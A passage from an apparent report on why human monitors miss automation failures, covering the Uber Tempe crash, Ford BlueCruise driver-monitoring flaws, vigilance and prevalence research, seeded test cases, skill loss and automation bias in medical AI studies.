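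The FAA first responded in November 2018 by adding to the pilots' procedure the signs of a false sensor reading and an instruction to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. Pilots still had to diagnose the fault amid the other alerts, and the Ethiopian crash followed four months later. Boeing also developed a software update with extra layers of protection and worked on new procedures and training.

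In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing and other airliner manufacturers to revisit every safety assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly to an uncommanded movement of the flight controls. The manufacturers were to consider all the alerts that could accompany the failure and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. The NTSB also asked for better methods of testing such assumptions during certification, and for cockpit tools that show pilots which action is most urgent. A joint FAA-industry study had already found in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

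### The Uber test car in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software did all the driving on a mapped route, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The following timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

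| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts no conflict with the car's path | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle; still predicts no conflict | Looking down |
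| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an imminent collision; suppresses braking without an alert | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator takes over | Starts to steer |

Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software also discarded an object's tracking history whenever it reclassified the object. It therefore treated a person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each either stationary or travelling along the next lane.

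Uber's engineers built in the one-second delay before braking because they were concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the operator received no alert when it began. When it ended, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision entirely, and by then it could not.

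Uber had also disabled the Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo expected their radars to interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements with its system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

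Uber's design depended on an attentive operator recognising a hazard and taking control in time. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show. Video showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including 23 separate glances in roughly the last three minutes before the crash. She had completed three weeks of training, driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received a performance award, so there was no sign in her record that she would be inattentive.

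Uber had other reasons to doubt its assumption. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. Managers rarely checked video from the operator-facing camera unless someone had reported a problem, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. Uber also trained operators to expect jaywalkers, so it knew about the hazard and relied on operators to handle it.

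In autumn 2017 Uber reduced the crew in each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The second person had logged unusual events, a task that a new tablet made simple enough for the remaining operator. The NTSB concluded that the change gave that operator more work and removed a useful layer of protection. A second person would probably also have made it harder for the operator to watch television. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor supervision as a contributing factor.

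Uber changed its software and the operator's job before it resumed testing in December 2018. The new software allowed for jaywalkers, kept an object's tracking history and no longer delayed emergency braking. Uber also left Volvo's safety systems on. It brought back the second crew member, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds.

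In Uber's own simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision, so better software might have been enough to prevent this crash. The changes to the operator's job protect against failures that the engineers have not yet found.

### Partly automated cars

A partly automated car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver must watch the road and take over when the system misses something. Many early systems checked that drivers were doing this by measuring the torque (turning force) that their hands applied to the steering wheel. The designers treated a hand on the wheel as a sign that the driver was paying attention.

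Steering-wheel torque is a poor proxy for attention because someone can hold the wheel while reading a phone. Torque sensing can also miss hands resting lightly on the wheel. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes a 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, in which Tesla's Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected torque for 25 seconds in total. Before a later Tesla crash in Mountain View, California, the driver was playing a game on a phone. The NTSB has urged six carmakers that relied on torque alone to find a better method.

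People can also learn to do only what stops a reminder. The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied drivers who used Volvo's Pilot Assist for a month. The IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that they were much more likely to check their phones or eat when the system was on, and that some did so while meeting its attention requirements. IIHS president David Harkey said that if drivers learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, "that's exactly what they'll do."

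Newer cars use a camera to track the driver's head and eyes, and software estimates whether the driver is looking at the windscreen, the central display or somewhere else. This is more direct evidence of attention than torque, but a driver can look at the road without noticing what is on it. Two fatal crashes in early 2024, both involving Ford Mustang Mach-Es in the hands-free mode of Ford's BlueCruise system, exposed more specific weaknesses.

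In San Antonio, a Ford Mach-E hit a stationary car at about 75 mph and killed that car's driver. Ford's system alerted drivers after they looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, but a glance back of just 0.2 seconds reset the timer. In the last five seconds before the crash, the Ford driver looked at the central display for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the display for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the display for 1 and the road for 0.2. The system classified this driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

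The NTSB calculated that the San Antonio driver had looked away from the road for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. That would have exceeded the limit set by Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, which expects a system to detect when a driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds within any 30. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds.

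In Philadelphia, a Ford Mach-E travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone hit two stationary cars and killed their drivers. The Ford's driver was impaired by alcohol and had probably been using a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The car's driver-monitoring camera, mounted on the steering column, could not capture objects between the wheel and the windscreen. When investigators put another driver in the same position and asked them to look at a phone, the system consistently recorded that driver as looking through the windscreen.

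The cars were also poorly equipped to stop by themselves. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control did not slow for stationary vehicles, because Ford worried that the system would mistake signs and bridges for cars and brake suddenly. Ford did not expect its automatic emergency braking to respond reliably in these conditions either. The owner's manual did not specifically mention the 65 mph limit. Like Uber, Ford reduced false braking by relying more on a person whose attention it could not reliably check.

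The IIHS and Consumer Reports had both rated BlueCruise favourably against its competitors, and the NTSB considered Ford's combination of gaze and torque monitoring better than torque monitoring alone. IIHS engineers test such systems by blocking the camera, hiding the driver's face and, in hands-free cars, having the driver hold a foam block the size of a phone, according to the IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*. These tests show whether a system detects certain kinds of inattention, but not whether it prevents crashes.

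In March 2026 the NTSB recommended that US regulators require driver monitoring that adds up short glances away from the road, can tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it, and times its alerts to minimise how long drivers look away. It asked Ford to make the same changes in new cars and to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use. The European Union required distraction warnings in new models from 2024 and in all new cars from July 2026. Shepardson reported that Ford said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration". The US road safety regulator had three investigations into BlueCruise pending at the time.

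Partial automation may have no safety benefit even with better monitoring. The IIHS's *partial automation safeguards* page describes partial automation as a convenience feature and says there is no evidence that it makes driving safer. In an IIHS comparison cited by the NTSB, Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features.

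Designers can also give the driver more to do. Some cars let drivers make small steering corrections without switching the system off. The IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey in which owners of these cars were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. This is promising, but people do not always do what they say they would, and the two groups of owners may differ in other ways.

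### What accident reports can and cannot establish

Detailed recordings let investigators find mechanisms that the people involved could not have described, such as a driver's 0.2-second glance resetting a timer. Investigators can also test an explanation, as they did with the phone on the steering wheel. One well-documented accident is enough to disprove an assumption that people will always respond in a certain way.

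Accident investigations cannot show how often designers are wrong to assume that operators will catch a problem. Investigators mostly study cases in which nobody prevented the harm, so a catch rate calculated from their files would be close to zero even if operators usually caught problems. The Lion Air crew that landed safely appears in the NTSB's account only because the same aircraft crashed on its next flight.

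Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the software was driving. Yet in the company's records of 37 earlier crashes and incidents, no test car hit a pedestrian. Operators may have prevented some collisions, but the NTSB does not say how many. Successful interventions can also go unrecorded. Ford's driver-monitoring module saves data after a crash, sudden braking by the driver or automatic emergency braking, so it saves nothing when a driver notices a stopped car early and slows down gently.

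Crash databases do not solve this problem. Manufacturers report crashes involving partly automated cars to US regulators, but the NTSB considers the resulting database incomplete. Ford learned about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from a post on an online forum. Tesla accounted for about 85% of the crashes reported between July 2021 and December 2025, but this figure does not measure its share of the harm, because Tesla detects many crashes through automatic data transmission and other companies may not hear about theirs.

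Hindsight also makes a hazard look more obvious than it was. After the Tempe crash, a police officer drove towards the site at 5 mph and could see a colleague standing in for the pedestrian from 637 feet away. This is good evidence that the road was bright enough, but the officer knew to look for someone there, and an operator travelling at 45 mph would not have known. The view was clear for at least 5.6 seconds, so the NTSB reasonably concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react, though nobody measured how many attentive operators would have reacted in time.

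Accident reports are also weak evidence that a proposed remedy will work. If carmakers require drivers to look at the road for longer, drivers may pay more attention, or they may get so many alerts that they stop responding. To find out which happens, researchers need experiments and data from ordinary driving, including trips on which nothing goes wrong.

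## Why do people miss failures when they monitor machines?

In an experiment, researchers decide when each failure occurs, so they can count both the ones people catch and the ones they miss. These experiments suggest several reasons why trained and willing people miss failures. Attention fades during a long watch, people are less likely to report things they rarely find, people who aren't controlling a system lose track of what it is doing, and skills weaken without use.

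### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for the faint blips that indicated German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, reports that these well-trained and motivated observers missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

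Mackworth studied a simplified version of the job. As Shalev recounts in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, participants watched a pointer move the same distance around a blank white dial every second. They had to report when it skipped a step, which it did twelve times in 20 minutes. Some watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them.

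In Mackworth's experiment, detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. Researchers call this decline in detecting rare signals the vigilance decrement. A break restored performance completely. In another condition, people received a telephone call after an hour urging them to try harder, and their detection rose sharply. But telling people in advance to be especially alert at a certain point, because an aircraft would be entering a danger zone, made no difference.

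Later laboratory experiments found that the decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15, so session length is an obvious thing to change. After the Tempe crash, Uber limited operators to four hours per shift in the driver's seat. That is many times longer than the decline took in these experiments, although a road gives people more to look at than Mackworth's dial did. Short breaks may be enough to limit it. In a 1958 experiment described in *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

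Designers can also change the signal. People detect brighter, louder and longer signals more reliably, though extending a signal beyond about four seconds adds little. Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over time when signals stay in place until someone notices them. A fault light that stays on is therefore much easier to monitor than one that flickers briefly, but this only helps with faults the machine can detect.

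### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory can help show whether people who report fewer faults over time have become worse at recognising them or less willing to report them. It starts by counting hits (reports of real faults) and false alarms (reports of faults that do not exist). When people monitor an AI's output for errors, the hit rate is the catch rate and the false alarm rate is the false override rate.

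Signal detection theory assumes that each case gives the observer some amount of evidence for a fault. Faulty cases give more evidence on average than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap, so no rule can separate them perfectly. Sensitivity, or *d'* ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion is the amount of evidence the observer requires before reporting a fault. Raising the criterion reduces both hits and false alarms, whereas greater sensitivity allows more hits without more false alarms.

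Psychologists have argued since 1963 about whether people become less sensitive to signals during a long watch or more reluctant to report them. A 1995 meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues covered 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority of them. In 2016 David Thomson and colleagues objected that observers in these experiments make so few false alarms that the rate can hardly fall. If people then become more reluctant to report anything, only their hits go down, and their calculated sensitivity falls as a result.

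Thomson's group tested the idea by asking people to pick out words for four-legged animals. For some participants, the non-targets included a few tempting words for animals without four legs. When the researchers analysed only the targets and these tempting words, the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared and the change in criterion remained. Other psychologists replied that the group had ignored much of the earlier literature. *The vigilance decrement* accepts that some measured losses of sensitivity are artefacts but considers it unwarranted to reject them all.

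A third possibility is that people sometimes stop attending altogether. Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani found evidence in 2021 of lower sensitivity, a higher criterion and more of these lapses. Another group applied their method to a large existing dataset and found lapses rather than a loss of sensitivity. The distinction matters to designers because a clearer display will not help someone who has stopped looking at it.

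### Why people miss rare faults

Even a tireless observer with constant sensitivity should report fewer faults when faults are rare. To see why, imagine an ideal observer who always sets the criterion where the expected cost of errors is lowest, and who has a *d'* of 2. Put the average evidence at −1 for sound cases and +1 for faulty ones. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the best criterion, *c*, as:

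*c* = ln *β* / *d'*

If correct decisions cost nothing, *β* is the odds against a fault multiplied by the cost of a false alarm relative to a miss. With *p* as the prevalence, the share of cases that contain a fault, this means:

*β* = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The catch rate is the share of faulty cases whose evidence exceeds *c*. At 50% prevalence with equal error costs, *β* is 1 and *c* is 0, halfway between the two averages. The evidence from faulty cases follows a bell curve centred on +1, so the observer catches the 84% of faults that lie above 0. At 1% prevalence, the odds against a fault are 99 to 1, which raises *c* to ln 99 / 2, or about 2.3, and the observer catches only about 10% of faults.

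The table shows the results for 10,000 cases.

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Catch rate | Faults missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 84% | 793 | 793 |
| 1% | 1 | 10% | 90 | 5 |
| 1% | 100 | 84% | 16 | about 1,580 |

The observer in the second row misses 90 of the 100 faults but is still doing the job as defined. Those misses and five false alarms add up to 95 errors. Keeping the criterion at 0 would have produced nearly 1,590, almost all of them false alarms. When faults are rare, an organisation that tells people to make as few mistakes as possible is in effect asking them to ignore most faults.

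Telling monitors how serious each error is changes this. When a miss is treated as 100 times as bad as a false alarm, that weighting almost exactly offsets the odds against a fault, and the catch rate returns to about 84%, with around 19 false alarms for every fault caught. Designers can do this calculation in advance and tell monitors how many false alarms are acceptable. Managers then have to accept them, because someone who is criticised for each false alarm will learn to weigh the errors differently from the official guidance. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* offers some experimental support, reporting that rewards reduce the tendency to miss rare targets.

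People shift their criterion less than the ideal observer does. In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, participants shifted in the right direction in all five conditions, but never far enough to maximise their reward. The 10% figure therefore describes the model and does not predict what would happen in a control room.

The model leaves out fatigue. Its ideal observer misses 90% of rare faults from the first minute, and a real person's catch rate can fall further as the watch goes on, a decline called the vigilance decrement. The effects of rarity and fatigue may be hard to separate in practice, because people often start a session expecting too many signals and report fewer as they learn how rare the signals are. A 1978 analysis of 30 studies found that this adjustment could explain much of the apparent decline over time.

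### Evidence for the prevalence effect

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. They usually study it with visual search tasks, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, cited in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the share of missed targets rose from 7% to 30% when prevalence fell from 50% to 1%.

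Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one (*g* = −1.80, 95% CI −2.14 to −1.46), but their sensitivity did not change reliably. The effect did not differ reliably between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport security officers, so expertise does not seem to protect people from it.

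The size of the effect in real work is less certain. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, a pattern that can arise when researchers publish only striking results, and Caruso and colleagues could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. The shift was also larger when people were told after each trial whether they had been right. If they are told after almost every trial that there was nothing to find, they quickly learn that targets are rare. Airport screeners and radiologists seldom get immediate feedback, so laboratory studies that provide it may overestimate the effect.

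Most of the studies used prevalences between 2% and 5%, but many real targets are far rarer. Screening finds three or four breast cancers per 1,000 women in North America, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied much lower rates with millions of trials from a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those appearing less than 0.15% of the time, the Association for Psychological Science reported in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. An AI's most dangerous errors may well be this rare.

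Some misses are slips of the hand. After answering "nothing there" hundreds of times in a row, people can press the same button again before they have finished thinking. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that misses of rare targets can be readily reduced, judging by its title, by letting people correct their last response. An undo button is easy to add, so it is worth trying before anything more elaborate.

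A recent experiment suggests that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander, rather than because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present on either 10% or 50% of trials. After a quarter of the trials, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and the researchers concluded that mind wandering accounted for most of the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare.

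This explanation needs further testing. On one of the researchers' two measures, statistical models with and without a direct effect of prevalence predicted people's accuracy on target trials about equally well. The participants also received no feedback, and Caruso and colleagues found smaller changes in criterion without feedback, so the design may have favoured the mind-wandering account. If that account is right, telling people the consequences of errors will help less than breaks or a more engaging task.

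### Seeded test cases

If people miss faults because they expect few, a designer can add seeded test cases, which are known faults that the organisation mixes into the normal work. If the ideal observer were checking 10,000 real cases at 1% prevalence, adding 1,000 seeded faults would raise the overall prevalence to 10%. An observer who could not tell seeded faults from real ones, and still treated all errors as equally bad, would then catch 46% of the real faults instead of 10%. False alarms would rise from about 5 to 180, and the observer would have 10% more cases to check.

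Many countries already require airports to use threat image projection, in which software inserts a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag. When the screener spots it, a message reveals that it was a test. In the US, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. Authorities use the system mainly to train and assess people, and seeded errors can also measure the share of errors a reviewer catches. The experiments on prevalence suggest that the insertions might themselves improve detection.

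Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether adding displays that contain a target helps people detect rare targets. They had 102 students search for a T among Ls. In the ordinary condition, 10% of 250 displays contained a T. In the seeded condition, about half the students also saw 50 extra displays with a T, scattered among the others, and were told the right answer after each one. The rest saw 50 extra displays in a single block, half of them with a T. Both arrangements improved detection on the original 250 displays. The students also searched longer before answering that no T was present, averaging 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8.

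The benefit depended on which targets the researchers seeded. In a second experiment, people searched for both a T and an O, and they got better at detecting each letter in proportion to how often it appeared among the test cases. Eye tracking suggested that the test cases drew people's gaze towards items that looked like the seeded target, without making them inspect more items overall. A hospital that seeds examples of its AI's known errors should therefore expect its radiologists to get better at finding those errors, but should not count on them getting better at finding new kinds.

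Seeding may also produce more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried measures such as slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved the detection of rare ones, but they also increased false alarms. Becker's students rarely raised false alarms in any condition, perhaps because a T is unmistakable once someone looks at it. Suspicious shapes in a bag or on a scan are more ambiguous.

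An organisation also has to compare seeding test cases with other uses of the same working time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that seeding did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people read each image. Double reading takes more staff time but does not require fictitious patients.

### Out of the loop

People who notice a machine's failure still have to understand it. Psychologists call the difficulty of taking over a task that a machine has been doing "out-of-the-loop performance". Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave the classic demonstration in a 1995 experiment. People made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend or choose an action. The researchers varied the level of automation from none to full, then made the system fail.

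People who relied on full automation took longer to make decisions after it failed and had poorer situation awareness. They had taken in the basic facts but were worse at working out what those facts meant for the task. Endsley and Kiris attribute this mainly to the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it. Intermediate levels of automation, which kept people involved in the decisions, impaired them less.

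Van Rooy cites the same work as evidence that too much information can overwhelm drivers, but overload is a different problem and needs its own remedy. Removing information from the display could make matters worse for someone who has already lost track of the situation. The remedy that follows from Endsley and Kiris's experiment is to give operators an active task that requires them to keep working out what is going on, such as choosing between the machine's options or predicting its next move. Gaube and colleagues also treat situation awareness as necessary for any safe handover from a failing AI.

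An active task may not be enough to help people notice when an AI fails gradually. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 48 doctors and final-year medical students classified heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The researchers told them the AI was 96% accurate. Over four blocks of ten recordings, its actual accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero. Half the participants had to classify each sound themselves before they saw the AI's answer.

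The AI was always wrong in the last block, so the participants' final accuracy of 58% was also the share of its errors they caught. Those who had classified the sounds first caught 52%, and the others caught 65%. The accuracy of the first group's initial answers had not fallen significantly during the experiment, so they could still do the task, but they often gave up a correct answer after seeing the AI's wrong one. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

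Real malfunctions may be easier or harder to spot than this one. Ten recordings per block gave people little time to detect a trend, but a fall to zero accuracy is more extreme than most failures would be. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra clue, but this may have confused people. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers watch for gradual decline because, unlike an individual doctor, they can compare results across many patients.

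### Skill loss

Some evidence from medicine now supports Bainbridge's warning that operators lose the skills they no longer use. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can highlight suspected growths on the screen. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without such software after they had begun using it.

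The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it. If the patients were otherwise similar, doctors missed adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found one.

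The study cannot establish that AI caused the fall, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. A change in workload or patient mix could also have lowered the rate. Sánchez (2026) reviews the study in *Augmentation or erosion?* and treats this kind of evidence as a reason for further research, because it comes from a single before-and-after comparison and does not show how large or lasting the effect is.

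Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have kept their skill but become used to waiting for the software to highlight something, and so searched less actively when it was off. A reminder or a different routine might fix this attention problem within a day, but a lost skill would take practice to rebuild. A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for some months, then test them all without it on recordings with a known number of adenomas.

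The possible loss must also be weighed against the software's benefit when it is working. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, AI assistance raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A clinic could benefit from the software on most days but, when the software breaks down, do worse than it did before adopting it.

Operators therefore need regular manual practice, with results recorded so that managers can see whether unaided performance is falling. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that asking doctors for their own assessment before they see the AI's might preserve their skills, though it would take extra time. They did not test this in their experiment, and their results give no reason to expect the same routine to improve the catch rate.

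### From the laboratory to real work

Psychologists disagree about how much Mackworth's clock reveals about people at work. Shalev concludes that sustained performance over long periods "is beyond human capacity". *In Search of Vigilance* (Hancock, 2013) argues instead that the situation causes the decrement. Observers are forced to watch a badly designed display, he argues, and they adapt by putting less effort into it. On this view, the job's designer is at fault, and the solution is to stop creating jobs that consist of enforced monitoring.

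Some laboratory results support Hancock's emphasis on the task. In several experiments from the 1960s, people monitored six to 36 signal sources for hours with little or no decline in performance, although they missed many signals throughout. Performance declined faster in other experiments with more complex displays, so giving people more to watch does not reliably prevent the decline.

The relevant evidence also depends on the type of work. In a typical vigilance experiment, the signal appears only briefly, which resembles the job of an operator watching a process. Radiologists and baggage screeners instead look at a still image until they decide to move on, so experiments on the prevalence effect match their work more closely. Professionals have shown this effect in controlled tests.

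Researchers need plenty of false alarms to measure sensitivity well, so they make the signals more frequent or harder to recognise. The vigilance researcher Harry Jerison objected in 1977 that observers in vigilance studies are notable for raising so few false alarms, and that a task altered to produce more might no longer be a vigilance task.

Hancock's proposal to design monitoring out of work has become harder to carry out as automation spreads, and Hancock (2017), in *On The Nature Of Vigilance*, accepts that vigilance is becoming more important. Where people still have to monitor machines, the half-hour figure from the laboratory is a reasonable first guess for session length. An organisation can check it by recording how detection changes during a real shift, since a single average for the whole shift would hide a decline.

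## Why do people accept bad advice and reject good advice?

An attentive reviewer can still accept an AI's mistake that they would not have made alone. This is automation bias, a term that the European Union's AI Act also uses. It leads to commission errors, where the reviewer acts on wrong advice, such as a flag on a healthy scan, and omission errors, where the reviewer fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Reviewers also reject correct advice, which can do as much harm when the machine is accurate.

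In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka measured both errors in 80 students who flew a simple simulated aircraft. They tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Skitka warned these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

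On average, students with the aid missed 2.4 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.2. Students with the aid also followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, although they could have spotted the mistakes by checking the gauges or map. Yet they gave more correct responses overall, 88.7 out of 100 against 83.7. They gave about six fewer correct responses than the other students on the 12 events where the aid failed, and about 11 more on the other 88. A designer who looked only at total accuracy would have seen an improvement and missed the new errors.

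### Wrong suggestions and missing alerts in mammography

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known medical experiment on commission errors. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI suggested a rating for each image. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

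| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The catch rate, in the last column, more than doubled with experience, but even the very experienced group misrated most images that came with a wrong suggestion. The middle column implies a false override rate of 18% to 20%, because a radiologist who misrated an image despite a correct suggestion must have departed from that suggestion. The same radiologists therefore rejected nearly a fifth of the correct suggestions and also failed to correct most of the wrong ones.

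These percentages do not predict what happens in a clinic. The researchers simulated the AI, and Sánchez points out that its 30% error rate in the main set was far above that of systems in clinical use. No patient's care depended on the ratings. Diagnostic Imaging adds that the researchers did not compare the results with readings done without AI. The images with wrong suggestions may have been harder to rate, so some of the errors would have happened anyway, though difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 60 percentage points. The high error rate could also have made the radiologists more cautious than they would be with a better system.

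*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) studied omission errors by comparing readings with and without AI. Ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, assessed 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. Of the 14 cancers that the tool missed, readers detected a median of 71% without the tool and 39% with it. Eye tracking showed slightly fewer fixations per second on these images with the tool (0.44) than without it (0.47).

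The tool's false alarms did not mislead readers in the same way. Readers gave the all-clear to the 14 healthy cases it had wrongly flagged 39% of the time with the tool and 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such case, in which the tool gave the flagged areas suspicion scores of 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without the tool, but only two did with it, perhaps because they found the low scores reassuring.

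Alternatively, the readers may have become less willing to report cancer by the second session, which would explain both changes. No group read the images twice without AI, so the study cannot rule this out. The researchers suggest that developers prioritise reducing missed cancers, because readers may be able to dismiss false alarms. They also advise against simply showing more prompts, since readers took 34 seconds over images with four or more prompts and 25 seconds over images with none.

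### Why people defer to a machine

Checking advice takes effort, and people tend to avoid effort. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and named this as one cause of automation bias. Earlier reviews they cite found that people trust a system too much when its output is hard to verify. Sánchez makes a similar point about medicine. A doctor can check a flagged area on a scan by looking at it, but checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. This could explain why detection tools have helped doctors more consistently than chatbots have, although no trial in Sánchez's review tested the idea.

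Checking automated advice is harder when other tasks also need attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, links complacency to situations in which manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Skitka's students had competing tasks, but those with the aid tracked the target no better than those without it, so any attention they saved on the gauges did not improve their tracking.

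People also learn to trust a machine that is usually right, because their checks rarely find anything wrong. But learned trust cannot be the whole explanation. Skitka's students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, yet they still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions.

People may also accept bad advice because they anchor on the AI's answer. If anchoring were the main cause, asking people to commit to their own answer first should help, but it did not improve the catch rate in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment.

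Some people may feel that the machine has taken over part of their responsibility. Skitka's students made more errors of both kinds if they agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility". But they answered this question after the flights, so some may have been explaining their behaviour in hindsight. In a second experiment, Skitka had students work alone or in pairs and told both members of each pair that they were responsible for monitoring. Adding a second person did not reduce either kind of error. Psychologists have often found that people make less effort in groups, and that may have happened here. However, the second person also had multiplication problems to solve.

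Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that omission errors that look like complacency may result from complex decisions under uncertainty. The absence of an alert is evidence against a problem. In Chavoshi and colleagues' test of bleed-detection software, an unflagged scan was about five times less likely to show a bleed than the average scan. A radiologist who needs more evidence before reporting a bleed on an unflagged scan is making some use of that difference.

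Giving a missing flag the same weight for every kind of bleed is a mistake. The software misses small bleeds more often than large ones, so when it raises no flag, the odds of a large bleed fall by a factor of about 24, but those of a small one by a factor of only four. A radiologist who knows only the software's overall accuracy cannot make this distinction.

Much of this may apply to advice in general. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

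### Flawed advice and trained doctors

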